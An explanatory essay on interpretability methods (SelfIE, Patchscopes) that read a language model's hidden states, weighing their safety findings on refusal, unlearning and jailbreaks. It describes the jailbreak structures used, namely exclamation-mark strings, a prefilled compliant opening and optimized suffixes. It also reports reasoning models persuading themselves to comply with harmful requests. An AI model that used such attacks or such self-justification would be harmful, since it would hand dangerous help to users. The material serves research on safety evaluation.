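# Reading harmful knowledge, jailbreaks and moral reasoning from a language model's hidden states

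## How a language model is made to describe its own hidden states

A hidden state is one of the many lists of numbers that a language model computes as it turns a prompt into an answer. Researchers can get a description of a hidden state in words by copying it from one run of the model into a second run, where they prompt the model to describe it. The technique belongs to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Older interpretability tools mostly return a single word or a label from a fixed list, while this one returns sentences on any subject the model can write about.

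Two groups published the method early in 2024. In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) had a chat model describe its own hidden states. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) set out a general scheme that includes SelfIE's procedure as one of its settings. Both papers appeared at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. Chen and colleagues immediately applied the method to safety questions, reading hidden states from a model facing a dangerous request, from the same model under an attack that broke its refusal, and from a model answering a moral dilemma in one word. How far those readings can be trusted depends on how the procedure works and on the few tests in which somebody knew the right answer beforehand.

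### Tokens, layers and refusals

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes it through a stack of layers to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It generates text by selecting one of those tokens, adding it to the sequence and running again. Llama 2 70B Chat, the Meta model that Chen and colleagues used for most of their work, has 80 layers. Each layer outputs a vector of several thousand numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state at that layer (the SelfIE paper calls it an embedding). A prompt of 50 tokens therefore produces 4,000 hidden states in this model, and a researcher can copy any of them.

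Each layer changes a hidden state in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second step, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the result for each token separately. Both steps add their output to what was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the rule as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

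where h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ. The hidden state at any layer is thus a running sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have since written into it.

A single vector can be worth reading because attention moves information between words. By the middle layers, the hidden state of the word "door" in a story may also contain the information that the door is closed, which attention has brought over from earlier in the text. If all layers add to the same running sum, the model may also be able to interpret a vector from layer 40 at layer 3. SelfIE depends on this. Chen and colleagues present it as a hypothesis and rely on their experiments to support it.

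During pretraining, the long first phase of training, a language model learns to predict internet text. It is not trained to treat a request for bomb instructions differently from any other text. Developers then train it further on model answers and on human judgements of which answers are better. One purpose of this further training is to curb harmful outputs, according to a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. The part that teaches a model to decline harmful requests is called refusal training. Developers can see from the model's answers whether refusal training has worked, but they cannot tell from its refusals whether the harmful material has also gone from its hidden states.

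### Jailbreak and prompt injection

Refusal training can fail against a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it has learned to refuse. NIST classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, meaning that the attacker types the prompt. In prompt injection, as the term is now used, somebody hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model reads them while working for a user who may not know about them. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and attributes it to the design of language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel.

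Even NIST's terms overlap. It also uses "direct prompt injection" for users who type instructions meant to override those of the application's developer, which a jailbreak can do. Still, an attack by the user calls for different defences from an attack by someone else, in which the user is often the victim.

The SelfIE paper calls its attack "prompt injection", but by present usage it is a jailbreak. The user's prompt contains the whole attack, which consists of a harmful request, a row of exclamation marks and the opening words of a compliant answer. Many people mixed up the two terms at the time. In March 2024, the month of the SelfIE preprint, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained on his weblog that he kept seeing people write "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking.

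### SelfIE step by step

Suppose a prompt contains a question about the highest mountain on Earth, and a researcher wants to know what information is in Llama 2 70B Chat's hidden state at the word "mountain" after layer 40. With Chen and colleagues' default settings, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and keep the hidden states.
2. Pick out the hidden state of "mountain" at layer 40.
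3. Write a second prompt, the inspection prompt. The user's turn in it holds nothing but a placeholder token, repeated five times. The model's reply already has an opening: "Sure, I'll summarize your message:".
4. Run the same model on the inspection prompt. At layer 3, overwrite the hidden states of all five placeholders with the vector from step 2, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. The model then continues the reply, one token at a time, with the same overwriting at every token.

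The text that follows the colon is the description. The vector is the only thing from the original prompt that enters the second run, so if the description mentions Nepal, either the vector contained information about Nepal or the model supplied it from its own weights.

Patching means copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another, and researchers had used it for years to find out which parts of a model matter for an answer. Chen and colleagues used it to get a description of the hidden state. Every chat model can summarise a message, so they asked the model for a summary and put the hidden state where the message would go. They did no training and used a second run of the inspected model to write the description. Later work has replaced this second run with decoders trained for the job.

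The wording of the inspection prompt biases the description. An opening that introduces a summary presupposes a message with content. The model has no natural way to continue that sentence with a statement that the vector is empty or illegible, so it will nearly always produce a fluent description.

Some evidence supports the choice of layer 3. Chen and colleagues tried different insertion layers on a task with known answers and found that accuracy was generally higher below layer 20. Later insertion may leave too few layers to carry the information from the placeholders to the point where the model writes. The drawback of early insertion is that a vector that has already passed through 40 layers then passes through almost all of the model's layers again, and those layers can add information to it.

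### Patchscopes as the general form

Ghandeharioun and colleagues treat such a procedure as a set of choices. The hidden state to be read comes from a particular prompt, position, model and layer. Five further settings, which their framework does not fix, determine what happens to it next.

| Choice | Setting in SelfIE | Other settings in Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection prompt | A request to summarise a message | "Tell me facts about X", or a few examples of a word repeated |
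| Position | Five placeholder tokens | One placeholder, often the last token |
| Layer of insertion | Layer 3 | The layer the vector came from, or the last layer |
| Transformation of the vector | None | A linear map learned from pairs of hidden states |
| Describing model | The inspected model itself | A larger model of the same family |

Several older tools are special cases of the framework. The logit lens, for instance, takes a hidden state from a middle layer and converts it directly into next-word probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. In the framework's terms, it inserts the hidden state at the last layer without transforming it.

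Ghandeharioun and colleagues fed the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales" to Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, and had it describe the hidden state of the final token at successive layers. At layers 1 and 2, the description was "Country in the United Kingdom", which fits the word "Wales" alone. At layer 4, the model described a title held by female sovereigns or queens consort, and at layer 5, the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales. It first identified Diana herself at layer 6. This is what we would expect if attention gradually draws in words further to the left.

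The description from layer 6 also gave the years of Diana's birth and death, her marriage to Prince Charles and her humanitarian work, none of which was in the prompt. The vector may have held those facts, or it may have held little more than her identity, and the model supplied the rest during the describing run. Ghandeharioun and colleagues state that the computation after patching can add information, so a description does not guarantee that the vector stored everything in it. They claim only that the original prompt can contribute nothing more once the vector has been taken from it, and that the description shows what the model can get out of the vector with its remaining layers. The distinction matters a great deal for finding out what the model was computing at that word, but less for finding out whether a model still holds dangerous knowledge, since the knowledge is in the model either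 way.

They also compared the method with probes, which are small classifiers trained on labelled hidden states to test whether a given property can be read from them. On twelve tasks of factual and commonsense knowledge with GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters, patching did significantly better than the probe on six and significantly worse on one. Patching recovered the chief executive from the hidden state of a company's name in 47.8% of cases, against 5.0% for the probe. However, the scoring favoured patching. Its answer counted as correct if the right word appeared within 20 generated tokens at any of the insertion layers, while the probe had to rank the right answer first. Half of the tasks also had fewer than 40 data points for training the probe. The result is good evidence that untrained description works on simple facts, but weaker evidence of how much better it is than probing.

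Patching has two technical weaknesses. The first is that when a vector is inserted at a later layer, the placeholder's own hidden states remain in the earlier layers and can influence what the model writes. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that this spoiled some of their longer descriptions. SelfIE inserts at layer 3, so few earlier layers contain these leftover states. The second weakness affects every untrained decoder. Barez and colleagues point out that a foreign vector in the middle of a prompt can put the model in a state that never occurred in training, where it may distort or lose some of the vector's information.

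### The relevancy score

A language model will finish a sentence it has begun, even if the hidden state contributes nothing more. Chen and colleagues give the example "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The hidden state might contain that whole thought, or only Mount Everest, with the model adding the rest as it would in any text about famous mountains.

Their answer is a relevancy score for each word of the description. They take the probability of the word with the hidden state inserted and subtract its probability without it:

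score of word i = P(word i | inspection prompt, words 1 to i−1, hidden state inserted) − P(word i | inspection prompt, words 1 to i−1)

The second term comes from the same inspection prompt with the placeholders unchanged. Strictly speaking, the score applies to tokens. The table shows the calculation for the Everest sentence, using invented probabilities.

| Word | With hidden state | Without | Score |
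|---|---|---|---|
| Mount | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Everest | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| is | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| a | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| popular | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| tourist | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| attraction | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

On these numbers, the hidden state accounts for "Mount Everest" and hardly affects the other words. The paper's figures use darker highlights for higher scores, so "Mount Everest" would be dark and the five words after it pale.

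Both probabilities in each row take the earlier words as given. When the model reaches "tourist", the run without the hidden state also has "Mount Everest is a popular" in front of it, which is enough to make "tourist" likely. The score for "tourist" could therefore be just as low if the vector did carry the idea of tourism, so two quite different hidden states can produce the same row of scores. The scores measure how much the vector added at each word, given the words before it, and can't show where the sentence as a whole came from.

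A high score shows that inserting the vector made the word more likely than a bare placeholder did. A vector that the model misreads can also produce a high score, so the score does not rule out a description that is wrong from its first word.

### The text-game test

Only one experiment in the SelfIE paper systematically measures whether descriptions are correct. It uses TextWorld, a program that generates text adventure games and records the true state of every object. Chen and colleagues generated 12,900 samples and set aside 3,400 of them for evaluation. A typical sample contains a description of a bedroom with a trunk, a bed and a closed wooden door leading east, followed by a question about the door. The right answer is "closed" and the wrong answer is "open".

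The researchers ran the model on the game text and copied the hidden state at the last mention of the object. The inspection prompt then named the object, listed its two possible states in random order and told the model to choose one of them. A description counted as correct if it contained the true state. The model got 60 to 80% of the objects right, depending on the layer the hidden state came from, with later layers doing better. Random guessing would get 50%.

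If doors in these games were usually closed, a model could score well from the word "door" alone. Chen and colleagues therefore balanced the samples so that a linear probe given only the object, or only the game text, could do no better than guess. For comparison, they trained linear probes on the hidden states, drawing on the other 9,500 samples, and found that SelfIE did about as well as a probe trained on 100 labelled examples. That is respectable for a method with no training, though 100 examples is a modest standard given how many were available.

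Smaller versions of Llama 2 did worse because they more often gave an answer other than the two states they were told to choose between. This happened in 27.17% of the 7B model's descriptions, 17.68% of the 13B model's and 3.84% of the 70B model's. Once Chen and colleagues removed those answers, the small models were about as accurate as the large one. The information was apparently just as readable in the small models' hidden states, and the failure occurred in the run that produced the description. This kind of failure matters for every later use of the method. It is easy to spot and discard when only two answers are permitted, but hard to detect in an open-ended summary, where a description that has drifted away from the vector looks like any other.

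The test was also easy in other ways. It concerned doors and trunks, which models are not trained to refuse to discuss. The original prompt told the model to track their states closely and expect a question at the end, which encouraged it to keep the answer available. The inspection prompt contained both candidate words, so the vector only had to favor one of them. In the safety demonstrations, the describing run had to produce its own words about material the model had learned to avoid, and there was no answer key. The 60 to 80% accuracy on the games therefore cannot show whether the descriptions in those demonstrations were more or less accurate.

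### Decodable, used, and the cause of an answer

Even a correct description doesn't show what the information was doing in the original run. In the closed-door example, if the description is "closed" and the door is closed, that information can be decoded from the hidden state. The model uses the information only if a later step of the original run draws on it, so that changing it would change something in what the model writes. That the information caused a particular answer is a further claim. When asked whether the player can walk east, the model may answer no because the door is closed, or because the game text mentions a wall.

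Decoding alone does not establish the stronger claims. Barez and colleagues make this point about probes, but it applies to any method that reads hidden states without intervening on them. A hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The decoding method may also be inferring the property from something correlated with it. Researchers have since questioned whether the descriptions reveal anything beyond what the prompt would suggest.

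To test for use, a researcher has to interfere with the original run. One way is to remove the information. If a probe has found a direction w in the space of hidden states that separates "closed" from "open", the researcher can subtract from the hidden state h the part that lies along w,

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and let the model carry on from h′. If its answers about the door get worse, it was relying on that information. If they stay the same, the result is inconclusive, since the model may hold the same fact in a second place, and the removal may have been incomplete. It may also have damaged neighbouring information, which would make a drop in performance misleading. The other way is to transplant. The researcher copies the relevant part of the hidden state from a run with a closed door into a run with an open one, and checks whether the answer moves towards "closed". Removal bears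 on whether the information is necessary for the answer, and transplanting on whether it is sufficient to produce it.

SelfIE's relevancy score measures how inserting the hidden state affects the words of the description. Chen and colleagues define it in the language of causal inference, as the "treatment effect" of the insertion. A high score on the word "urgent" would show that the hidden state made the second run more likely to produce "urgent". It would not show whether a sense of urgency had led the model to comply with a harmful request in the first run. To test that, somebody would have to remove the urgency from the first run and see whether the model then refused.

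## Harmful knowledge behind a refusal

Chen and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B Chat how to build a Molotov cocktail, and the model replied that it could not fulfil the request. They then copied hidden states from that run and had the same model describe them. The descriptions listed materials for the weapon.

Chen and colleagues did not use their default request for a summary here. The model's reply opened with "Sure, the materials mentioned in the message are:", although the user had mentioned no materials. They print three of the resulting lists, from layers 15, 20 and 75. Each has three or four items, and the lists overlap but differ on one of the main materials. The three hidden states come from the pieces "ov", "ck" and "tail" of the weapon's name.

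Another figure shows the whole prompt as a grid, with a column for every token and a row for every layer. Colours mark descriptions that contain certain keywords, all names of ordinary household goods. Chen and colleagues write that hidden states yielding harmful materials "exist widely in the model". They conclude that existing alignment techniques, including refusal training, hide harmful responses only "on the surface" and leave the knowledge in place. In the figure's caption, they go further and locate the knowledge in the model's reasoning.

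The only grid printed for comparison shows a similar request after an attempt to erase the knowledge. No grid shows a harmless question about the same weapon, so we can't tell how often the keywords would have appeared anyway. The grid's columns for "How to make" do allow one check. Attention brings in information only from earlier tokens, so the hidden states there cannot contain anything about a weapon that the user names afterwards. A keyword in those columns would have to come from the describing run.

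### Four meanings of "harmful knowledge"

The claim that a model still has harmful knowledge when it refuses a request could mean at least four things, some much more worrying than others.

| Meaning | Evidence that would show it | What the lists of materials show |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises the topic | Descriptions that fit this weapon and no other | They support it |
| It associates the topic with dangerous objects | Correct materials that the prompt did not mention | They support it for the model as a whole, but not for the hidden state |
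| It stores a usable procedure | Steps in the right order, with amounts and conditions, that an expert judges workable | Almost nothing |
| It was about to state the procedure | An intervention on the original run that removes the refusal and releases the answer | Nothing |

Recognizing what a user is asking about is harmless, and a model needs to do it to have a basis for refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports signs of this recognition in hidden states. At the end of the user's instruction, hidden states clustered by whether the instruction was harmful. At the tokens that the chat format adds after the instruction, they clustered by whether the model refused. The two groupings did not always match. When the researchers left out the added tokens, the refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 100% to 85.3% for the 7B Llama 2 chat model and from 96% to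 58.9% for an 8B Llama 3 model. Some of the refusal therefore depends on positions after the weapon's name, where Chen and colleagues took their three examples.

Associating a weapon with its materials goes a little further. Anyone who has read a few news reports about riots could probably name the materials, and a model trained on much of the internet will have learned them too. Knowing them falls short of knowing how to make the weapon. This gap is far wider for weapons that are hard to build, and the working method is what developers most want to keep from users.

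The lists contain no steps, amounts or order of work, so the demonstration provides no evidence that the model has a procedure. It doesn't rule one out either, because the inspection prompt was only for materials.

The idea that the model was about to give the answer has the least support, although the caption's mention of reasoning suggests something like it. The weapon's name comes before the end of the user's question. The model chooses the first word of its reply at the last token of the prompt, so a prepared answer would most plausibly be found there. Even a list of materials from that position would show only that the information could be decoded.

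The SelfIE paper's better evidence for a stored procedure comes from the model's ordinary output. Under a jailbreak, the same model began to give instructions for the weapon. Across 388 harmful requests, it gave harmful information 89.06% of the time with the jailbreak and 1.84% without it. Chen and colleagues did not report whether the instructions were correct, but the model could evidently produce more than a list of objects.

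### How the describing run could supply the list

Chen and colleagues treat the materials as something they found in the hidden state. The same lists could have come about in another way.

1. The original run reaches the weapon's name. The hidden state there encodes the topic, perhaps together with the fact that the user wants to build one, and contains no materials.
2. The researcher inserts this vector into the inspection prompt, where it acts much like the name of the weapon.
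3. The describing model is Llama 2 70B Chat again. Whatever it learned about the weapon in pretraining is in its weights during the second run too.
4. Its reply already begins with "Sure", so it is past the point where a refusal would normally start. The rest of the opening tells it that the message mentions materials.
5. The model completes the sentence with the materials it associates with the weapon.

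A list produced in this way would look the same as one read out of the hidden state. The inspection prompt would in effect be a prefill attack, a jailbreak in which someone writes the start of the model's reply and the model continues it. A researcher could easily test this by replacing the placeholders with the weapon's name and keeping the same opening. If the model then produced similar lists, the hidden states would have contributed no more than the name does.

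One description elsewhere in the paper looks like a case of this. After the attempt to erase the knowledge, Chen and colleagues print a description of a hidden state at the word "build", which comes before the weapon's name and so can contain nothing about it. The description still listed glue, wood and a screwdriver, which nobody had mentioned. A model might list these if it had to name materials based only on the idea of building. But the edit had rewarded harmless descriptions, which could also explain the list, so the example is suggestive at best.

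The three printed lists differ, which also fits this explanation, since a model that generates a new list each time will vary it. But the method might also have misread the same stored list in different ways, and three examples are too few to tell. Controlled tests on other subjects provide stronger support. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that describing models output facts that they had learned but the inspected model had not.

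The claim that Llama 2 still contains harmful knowledge still stands, since the same model wrote the lists. But it is unclear whether the model had retrieved the materials during the run in which it refused, and was holding them across many layers and positions. If it had not, the coloured grid shows only where the model represents the topic.

### What a high relevancy score would settle

A high relevancy score for a material rules out the possibility that the inspection prompt would have produced the word just as readily by itself, as it might have produced "wood" or "paper" in answer to any question about materials. It also rules out the possibility that the word followed only from earlier items on the list.

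It cannot distinguish a vector that contains the materials from one that contains only the topic. In the second case, the describing model works out the topic from the vector and then draws on its own knowledge, so that roughly

score of a material ≈ P(material | topic) − P(material | bare placeholders)

The first term is large whenever the describing model has learned the subject well. With invented numbers, if it outputs the name of a certain material with probability 0.55 when given the topic and 0.03 when given only placeholders, the score is 0.52. A vector that already contained the material could produce the same score. The score correctly shows that inserting the vector caused the word to appear, but the vector may have supplied only the topic, with the material coming from the describing model's training.

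A low score is also weak evidence, as in the Everest example. Once two or three items have revealed which weapon is being described, the next item can score low even if the vector contained that item.

### Controls that would decide the matter

The simplest control is to ask harmless questions about the same weapon. A researcher could run "How to build a Molotov cocktail?" alongside "Who first threw a Molotov cocktail?", which differ before the weapon's name only in their opening words, and read the same tokens at the same layers with the same inspection prompt. If both prompts produce the same materials equally often, the lists reflect the weapon's name rather than the user's wish to build it. If the request for instructions produces more materials, something about the request matters, but the hidden state might contain either retrieved materials or just the idea of building the weapon,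 from which the describing model supplies them. The researcher would need to test dozens of weapons and phrasings, since a single pair could differ by chance.

Separating those two possibilities requires descriptions from a model that lacks the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) released suitable models with *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, using the same architecture but different data. One was trained on all the data. For another, they removed documents containing terms associated with dangerous biology, which made up 8.42% of the pretraining documents, so the experiment would have to use biology instead of incendiary weapons. A researcher would copy hidden states from the unfiltered model and have the filtered one describe them. If its descriptions contained correct specifics that it could not produce when given the topic in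 words, those specifics must have been in the vectors.

Swapping the two models' roles would test the rival explanation directly. The unfiltered model would describe the filtered model's hidden states, so any specialised facts in the descriptions that the filtered model lacks must come from the unfiltered model.

A failure to describe the knowledge would be harder to interpret than a success. The two models were trained separately, so one may be unable to interpret a vector from the other. The researcher would need to learn a map between their hidden states, using harmless text so that the describing model doesn't learn the missing facts. Li and colleagues had mostly poor results when they moved hidden states between two model families. The models from *Deep Ignorance* also have no chat training, so the inspection prompt would have to be a sentence to complete. The researcher should first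 check that the describing model can read other facts it lacks, such as the state of a door in a text game.

A describing model can also leave out something that its own hidden states contain. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) studied describing models trained to answer questions about hidden states. The inspected models had learned to use a secret word without saying it. In the condition with the clearest effect, a describing model trained on hidden states from an ordinary model named the secret word 94% of the time. One trained on hidden states from a model with the same secret named it 35% of the time, although probes could still find the word inside the describing model. A description that omits something is therefore weak evidence that the inspected model has forgotten it.

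Neither control would show that the model stores a usable procedure. To test for one, the inspection prompt has to ask for steps, and an expert has to score the descriptions for correct order, missing steps and errors that would make the method fail. The expert should not know which descriptions came from hidden states and which the model wrote from the topic alone. Only the difference between the two groups' scores measures what the hidden states add. To keep dangerous instructions out of the experiment, researchers could train a model to refuse questions about something harmless, such as a particular bookbinding method, and publish the whole answer key.

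### Knowledge after refusal training and unlearning

Researchers can test more directly whether knowledge remains in a model by measuring how much training it takes to bring the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues summarise earlier work in which several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undid safeguards added after pretraining. That result alone doesn't prove the knowledge was still there, because training on dangerous text can also teach a model things it never knew. But such teaching appears to be slow. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after pretraining that they tested for comparison. If a safeguard fails after a few hundred steps, then, the knowledge was most likely still in the weights. The results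 concern biology in fairly small models, but they support Chen and colleagues' view that safety training often changes a model only superficially.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, measured hidden knowledge against an answer key. They studied Chinese open-weight models whose developers had trained them to avoid politically sensitive subjects, which the models do by refusing, deflecting or stating falsehoods. The key contained more than 1,500 facts about 90 questions, taken from an uncensored model and checked by another. Training the models to be honest about unrelated subjects brought out many more of the facts, nearly three times as many in one model. The new training data contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the models must have known the facts already. For one of the two main models, writing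 the start of the model's reply for it also brought out more true facts, as we would expect from the rival explanation of SelfIE's lists.

Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over those they always refused. Their results show that a model can retain knowledge it suppresses, but they are weak evidence of how much it retains about questions it consistently refuses. The results also may not transfer from political history to weapon-making, where much of the useful knowledge lies in the details of a procedure.

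Some developers try to remove harmful knowledge from a model, rather than only train it to refuse. Researchers call this unlearning. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, warns that if unlearning is judged only by whether the answer disappears, the model can keep the knowledge and refuse to answer, or make something up. *GONE* (2026) tests for retained knowledge with a score based on questions about facts closely related to the deleted one. If the model still answers those consistently, it has probably learned to avoid one question without losing much of what it knew. *GONE* counts refusals separately so that they aren't mistaken for forgetting.

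A model may also be able to infer a fact it no longer recalls. Suppose unlearning has removed the name of a woman's father, but the model still knows who her brother is and who his father is. It can infer her father's name from those two facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that this kind of recovery often succeeds, and proposes finding the chains of supporting facts and cutting them at as few points as possible. A model might likewise reconstruct a deleted step of a dangerous procedure from general chemistry. Searching its hidden states for the complete procedure would then miss the danger.

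*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) comes closest to what Chen and colleagues were attempting, because it looks for leftover knowledge in the model's internal representations. Let Y be the thing the model should forget, B the original model's representations and U those of the model after unlearning. The information that B carries about Y then splits into two parts:

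I(Y; B) = information only in B + information shared by B and U

The part found only in B is what unlearning removed, and the shared part is the residual knowledge. The closer the shared part is to zero, the more confident an auditor can be in the unlearning. Unlike SelfIE's keyword grid, this gives the auditor a quantity to measure before and after unlearning. But it still measures information about a chosen target, and a model could retain plenty of information about a weapon without retaining a method for making one.

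Unlearning does not always leave recoverable knowledge behind. In the experiments on image-and-text models, the researchers also tried to recover the removed knowledge by forcing the model to choose between answers, rearranging the options and using adversarial prompts. They found no evidence in these tests that the knowledge was still there.

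## A jailbreak described as urgency

Chen and colleagues also used their method to explain how the jailbreak worked. They copied hidden states from a run in which Llama 2 70B Chat complied with the attack prompt, and had the model describe them. Descriptions from the early layers mentioned urgency, which the researchers traced to the row of exclamation marks in the prompt. Descriptions from the late layers mentioned a user in crisis, and in the last ones the model was complying to avoid the user's aggression.

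They concluded that the exclamation marks cause the jailbreak by creating "a sense of urgency" that leads the model to follow the user's instruction. This is right only if the hidden states contain the idea of urgency, the exclamation marks make the model comply, and they do so by creating that urgency. The descriptions are evidence only for the first of these conditions.

Even that evidence is weaker than it looks, because a vector that carried little more than exclamation marks could also produce a description of urgency. The internet text used to train models contains many urgent or angry messages with rows of exclamation marks, and the default inspection prompt asks for a summary of a message. The describing run could therefore infer from the punctuation alone that the sender is agitated. A researcher could check this by replacing the placeholders with typed exclamation marks and reading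 the summary.

Each description comes from a separate run in which the model has no access to the others, so the sequence from urgency to crisis to compliance isn't necessarily a train of thought, even though it reads like one. Successive layers also share much of their content because each adds to the same running sum, so a theme can recur in the descriptions without any layer having acted on it. The wish to avoid aggression is the hardest part to accept because a description alone cannot establish a motive.

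### Other possible causes in the same prompt

The prompt contained a harmful request and exclamation marks, but it also imitated the layout of a conversation and supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. The last two features are both plausible causes of the jailbreak.

The compliant opening works much like the prefill attack described earlier, except that the user types it into the prompt. A language model continues the text it receives, and a refusal is unlikely to follow an agreement to help.

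The imitated layout could matter because whether a model refuses depends partly on the chat's format. As the previous section described, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that chat models refused less often without the tokens that normally follow the user's instruction. Text that resembles those tokens might also interfere with refusal, though the experiment did not test imitations.

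The exclamation marks may also be only filler. Chen and colleagues credit the attack to Zou and colleagues (2023), who developed an automatic search for strings of tokens that make a model comply. Those strings work because the search has optimized them, but a row of identical punctuation marks looks more like the placeholder that the search would replace than like its result. If the marks were filler, they may have contributed little, and the attack's effect came mostly from the rest of the prompt.

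We can't settle this from the success rates given earlier, because they compare the full attack with no attack. Chen and colleagues report no run without the exclamation marks. The reading of urgency comes from a single prompt, so we also can't tell whether other successful attacks would produce the same descriptions.

### Varying one element at a time

The missing runs would distinguish between the possible causes. In the table below, the first and last rows give the rounded published compliance rates. The two middle rows are invented to show what each explanation predicts.

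| Prompt | If the exclamation marks do the work | If the compliant opening does the work | If the attack needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Attack without exclamation marks | 5% | 88% | 10% |
| Attack without compliant opening | 85% | 4% | 8% |
| Whole attack | 89% | 89% | 89% |

All three explanations fit the published figures equally well. Removing one element at a time would help distinguish them, but it could miss a cause. If the exclamation marks and the compliant opening were each enough to break the refusal, removing only one would leave compliance high, and neither would seem to matter. The researcher therefore also has to add each element to the plain request by itself.

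With three elements (the exclamation marks, the imitated layout and the compliant opening), there are 2³ = 8 versions of the prompt. The average effect of the exclamation marks is

effect = average of [compliance with the marks − compliance without them]

taken over the four combinations of the other two elements. If the four differences vary widely, the marks depend on what accompanies them, and the average will hide this. The researcher should also replace the marks with an equal number of full stops in some runs, because deleting them shortens the prompt as well as removing a sign of urgency.

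If the exclamation marks do raise compliance, it might be because they convey urgency or because an unusual string of tokens disturbs refusal for some other reason. To test this, a researcher could state the urgency in plain words without the marks, and in other runs keep the marks but have the user say there is no hurry. If urgency is the cause, stating it should raise compliance, and denying it should lower compliance.

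The descriptions need the same test. The researcher would read the same tokens at the same layers in every version of the prompt, and someone who doesn't know which version each description came from would record whether it mentions urgency. If removing the exclamation marks also removes urgency from the descriptions, but the model still complies, then the descriptions picked up a real feature of the prompt that played no part in the jailbreak. If the descriptions still mention urgency without the marks, it must come from another part of the prompt or from the describing run.

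An easier check, with no new prompts, could use the 388 requests that Chen and colleagues already ran. The attack failed on about 11% of them, or roughly 42, although those prompts contained the same exclamation marks. If urgency drives compliance, it should appear less often in the descriptions of failed attempts than in those of successful ones. This would be a weak test, since the attack may have failed on those requests because they were the most dangerous.

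The strongest test would change the hidden states. A researcher could estimate a direction for urgency from pairs of harmless messages, one urgent and one calm, and subtract it during the jailbroken run, using the formula given earlier for removing information. It would strongly support the urgency account if the model then refused, but still complied when a random direction of the same size was subtracted instead. Chen and colleagues made the attack mostly fail by editing the model, but their edit targeted harmful materials, so it didn't test the role of urgency.

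### Perceived harmfulness

Other researchers have tested what changes inside a model when it complies with a harmful request, mostly by measuring directions in its hidden states instead of asking for descriptions. Their results suggest that a prompt can weaken refusal without changing how harmful the model represents the request to be.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found a direction for harmfulness by averaging the hidden states of harmful instructions at the last token of the instruction and subtracting the average for harmless ones. It found a direction for refusal at the last token of the whole prompt. To test whether the two directions do different things, the researchers took harmless instructions, such as a question about how to "kill" the lights in a room, and added a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm. The model normally answers no. Adding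 the harmfulness direction to its hidden states tended to change the answer to yes, while adding the refusal direction tended to leave it at no. If the two directions represented the same thing, they should have moved the answer the same way.

Using the harmfulness direction, the researchers found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signals but leave the representation of harm largely intact. They tested optimized strings like those Zou and colleagues developed, and one of their models was Llama 2 Chat 7B. A simpler explanation of the SelfIE jailbreak is therefore possible, in which the prompt suppresses refusal directly, without the model having to infer that the user is desperate.

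*HARC* (2026), a later study of the same two directions, measured the angle between them at each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B they diverged most in the late layers, and the researchers found a similar structure across five model families. When two directions are nearly at right angles, a hidden state can move along one without moving along the other. The researchers hypothesize that some jailbreaks exploit this, but the angle alone shows only that such a jailbreak is possible.

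Perceived harmfulness does fall in another kind of failure. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The models had been further trained on harmless subjects such as mathematics and code. Given a plainly harmful request and no attack, they often justified complying in their chain of thought, then complied. One model, asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details, wrote that the user might be a security professional testing defences.

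Across 313 harmful prompts, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning models did so 60 to 95% of the time. Between 20 and 60% of those harmful answers followed at least one sentence of self-persuasion. When asked directly, the three models that Yong and Bach tested on this still classified 95 to 99% of the prompts as unsafe.

For a closer look, Yong and Bach derived one direction for compliance and one for perceived harmfulness from contrasting answers by a 7B Qwen model. They measured how far the hidden states of S1.1-7B, a reasoning model built from it, moved along each. Their score at a given layer is

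score = (h · v) / ‖V‖

where h is the hidden state at the end of a sentence, v is the direction at that layer, and V is all the layers' directions joined into one long vector. The division puts the layers on a common scale.

They then tested the effect of individual sentences of reasoning by replacing them, which nobody reported doing for the exclamation marks. Whenever GPT-5, acting as a judge, classed a sentence as self-persuasion, they stopped the model and had it write that sentence again until GPT-5 no longer did, keeping everything before it the same. In 102 cases they had annotated by hand, the original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The replacements lowered compliance by 0.2 and raised perceived harmfulness by 0.1.

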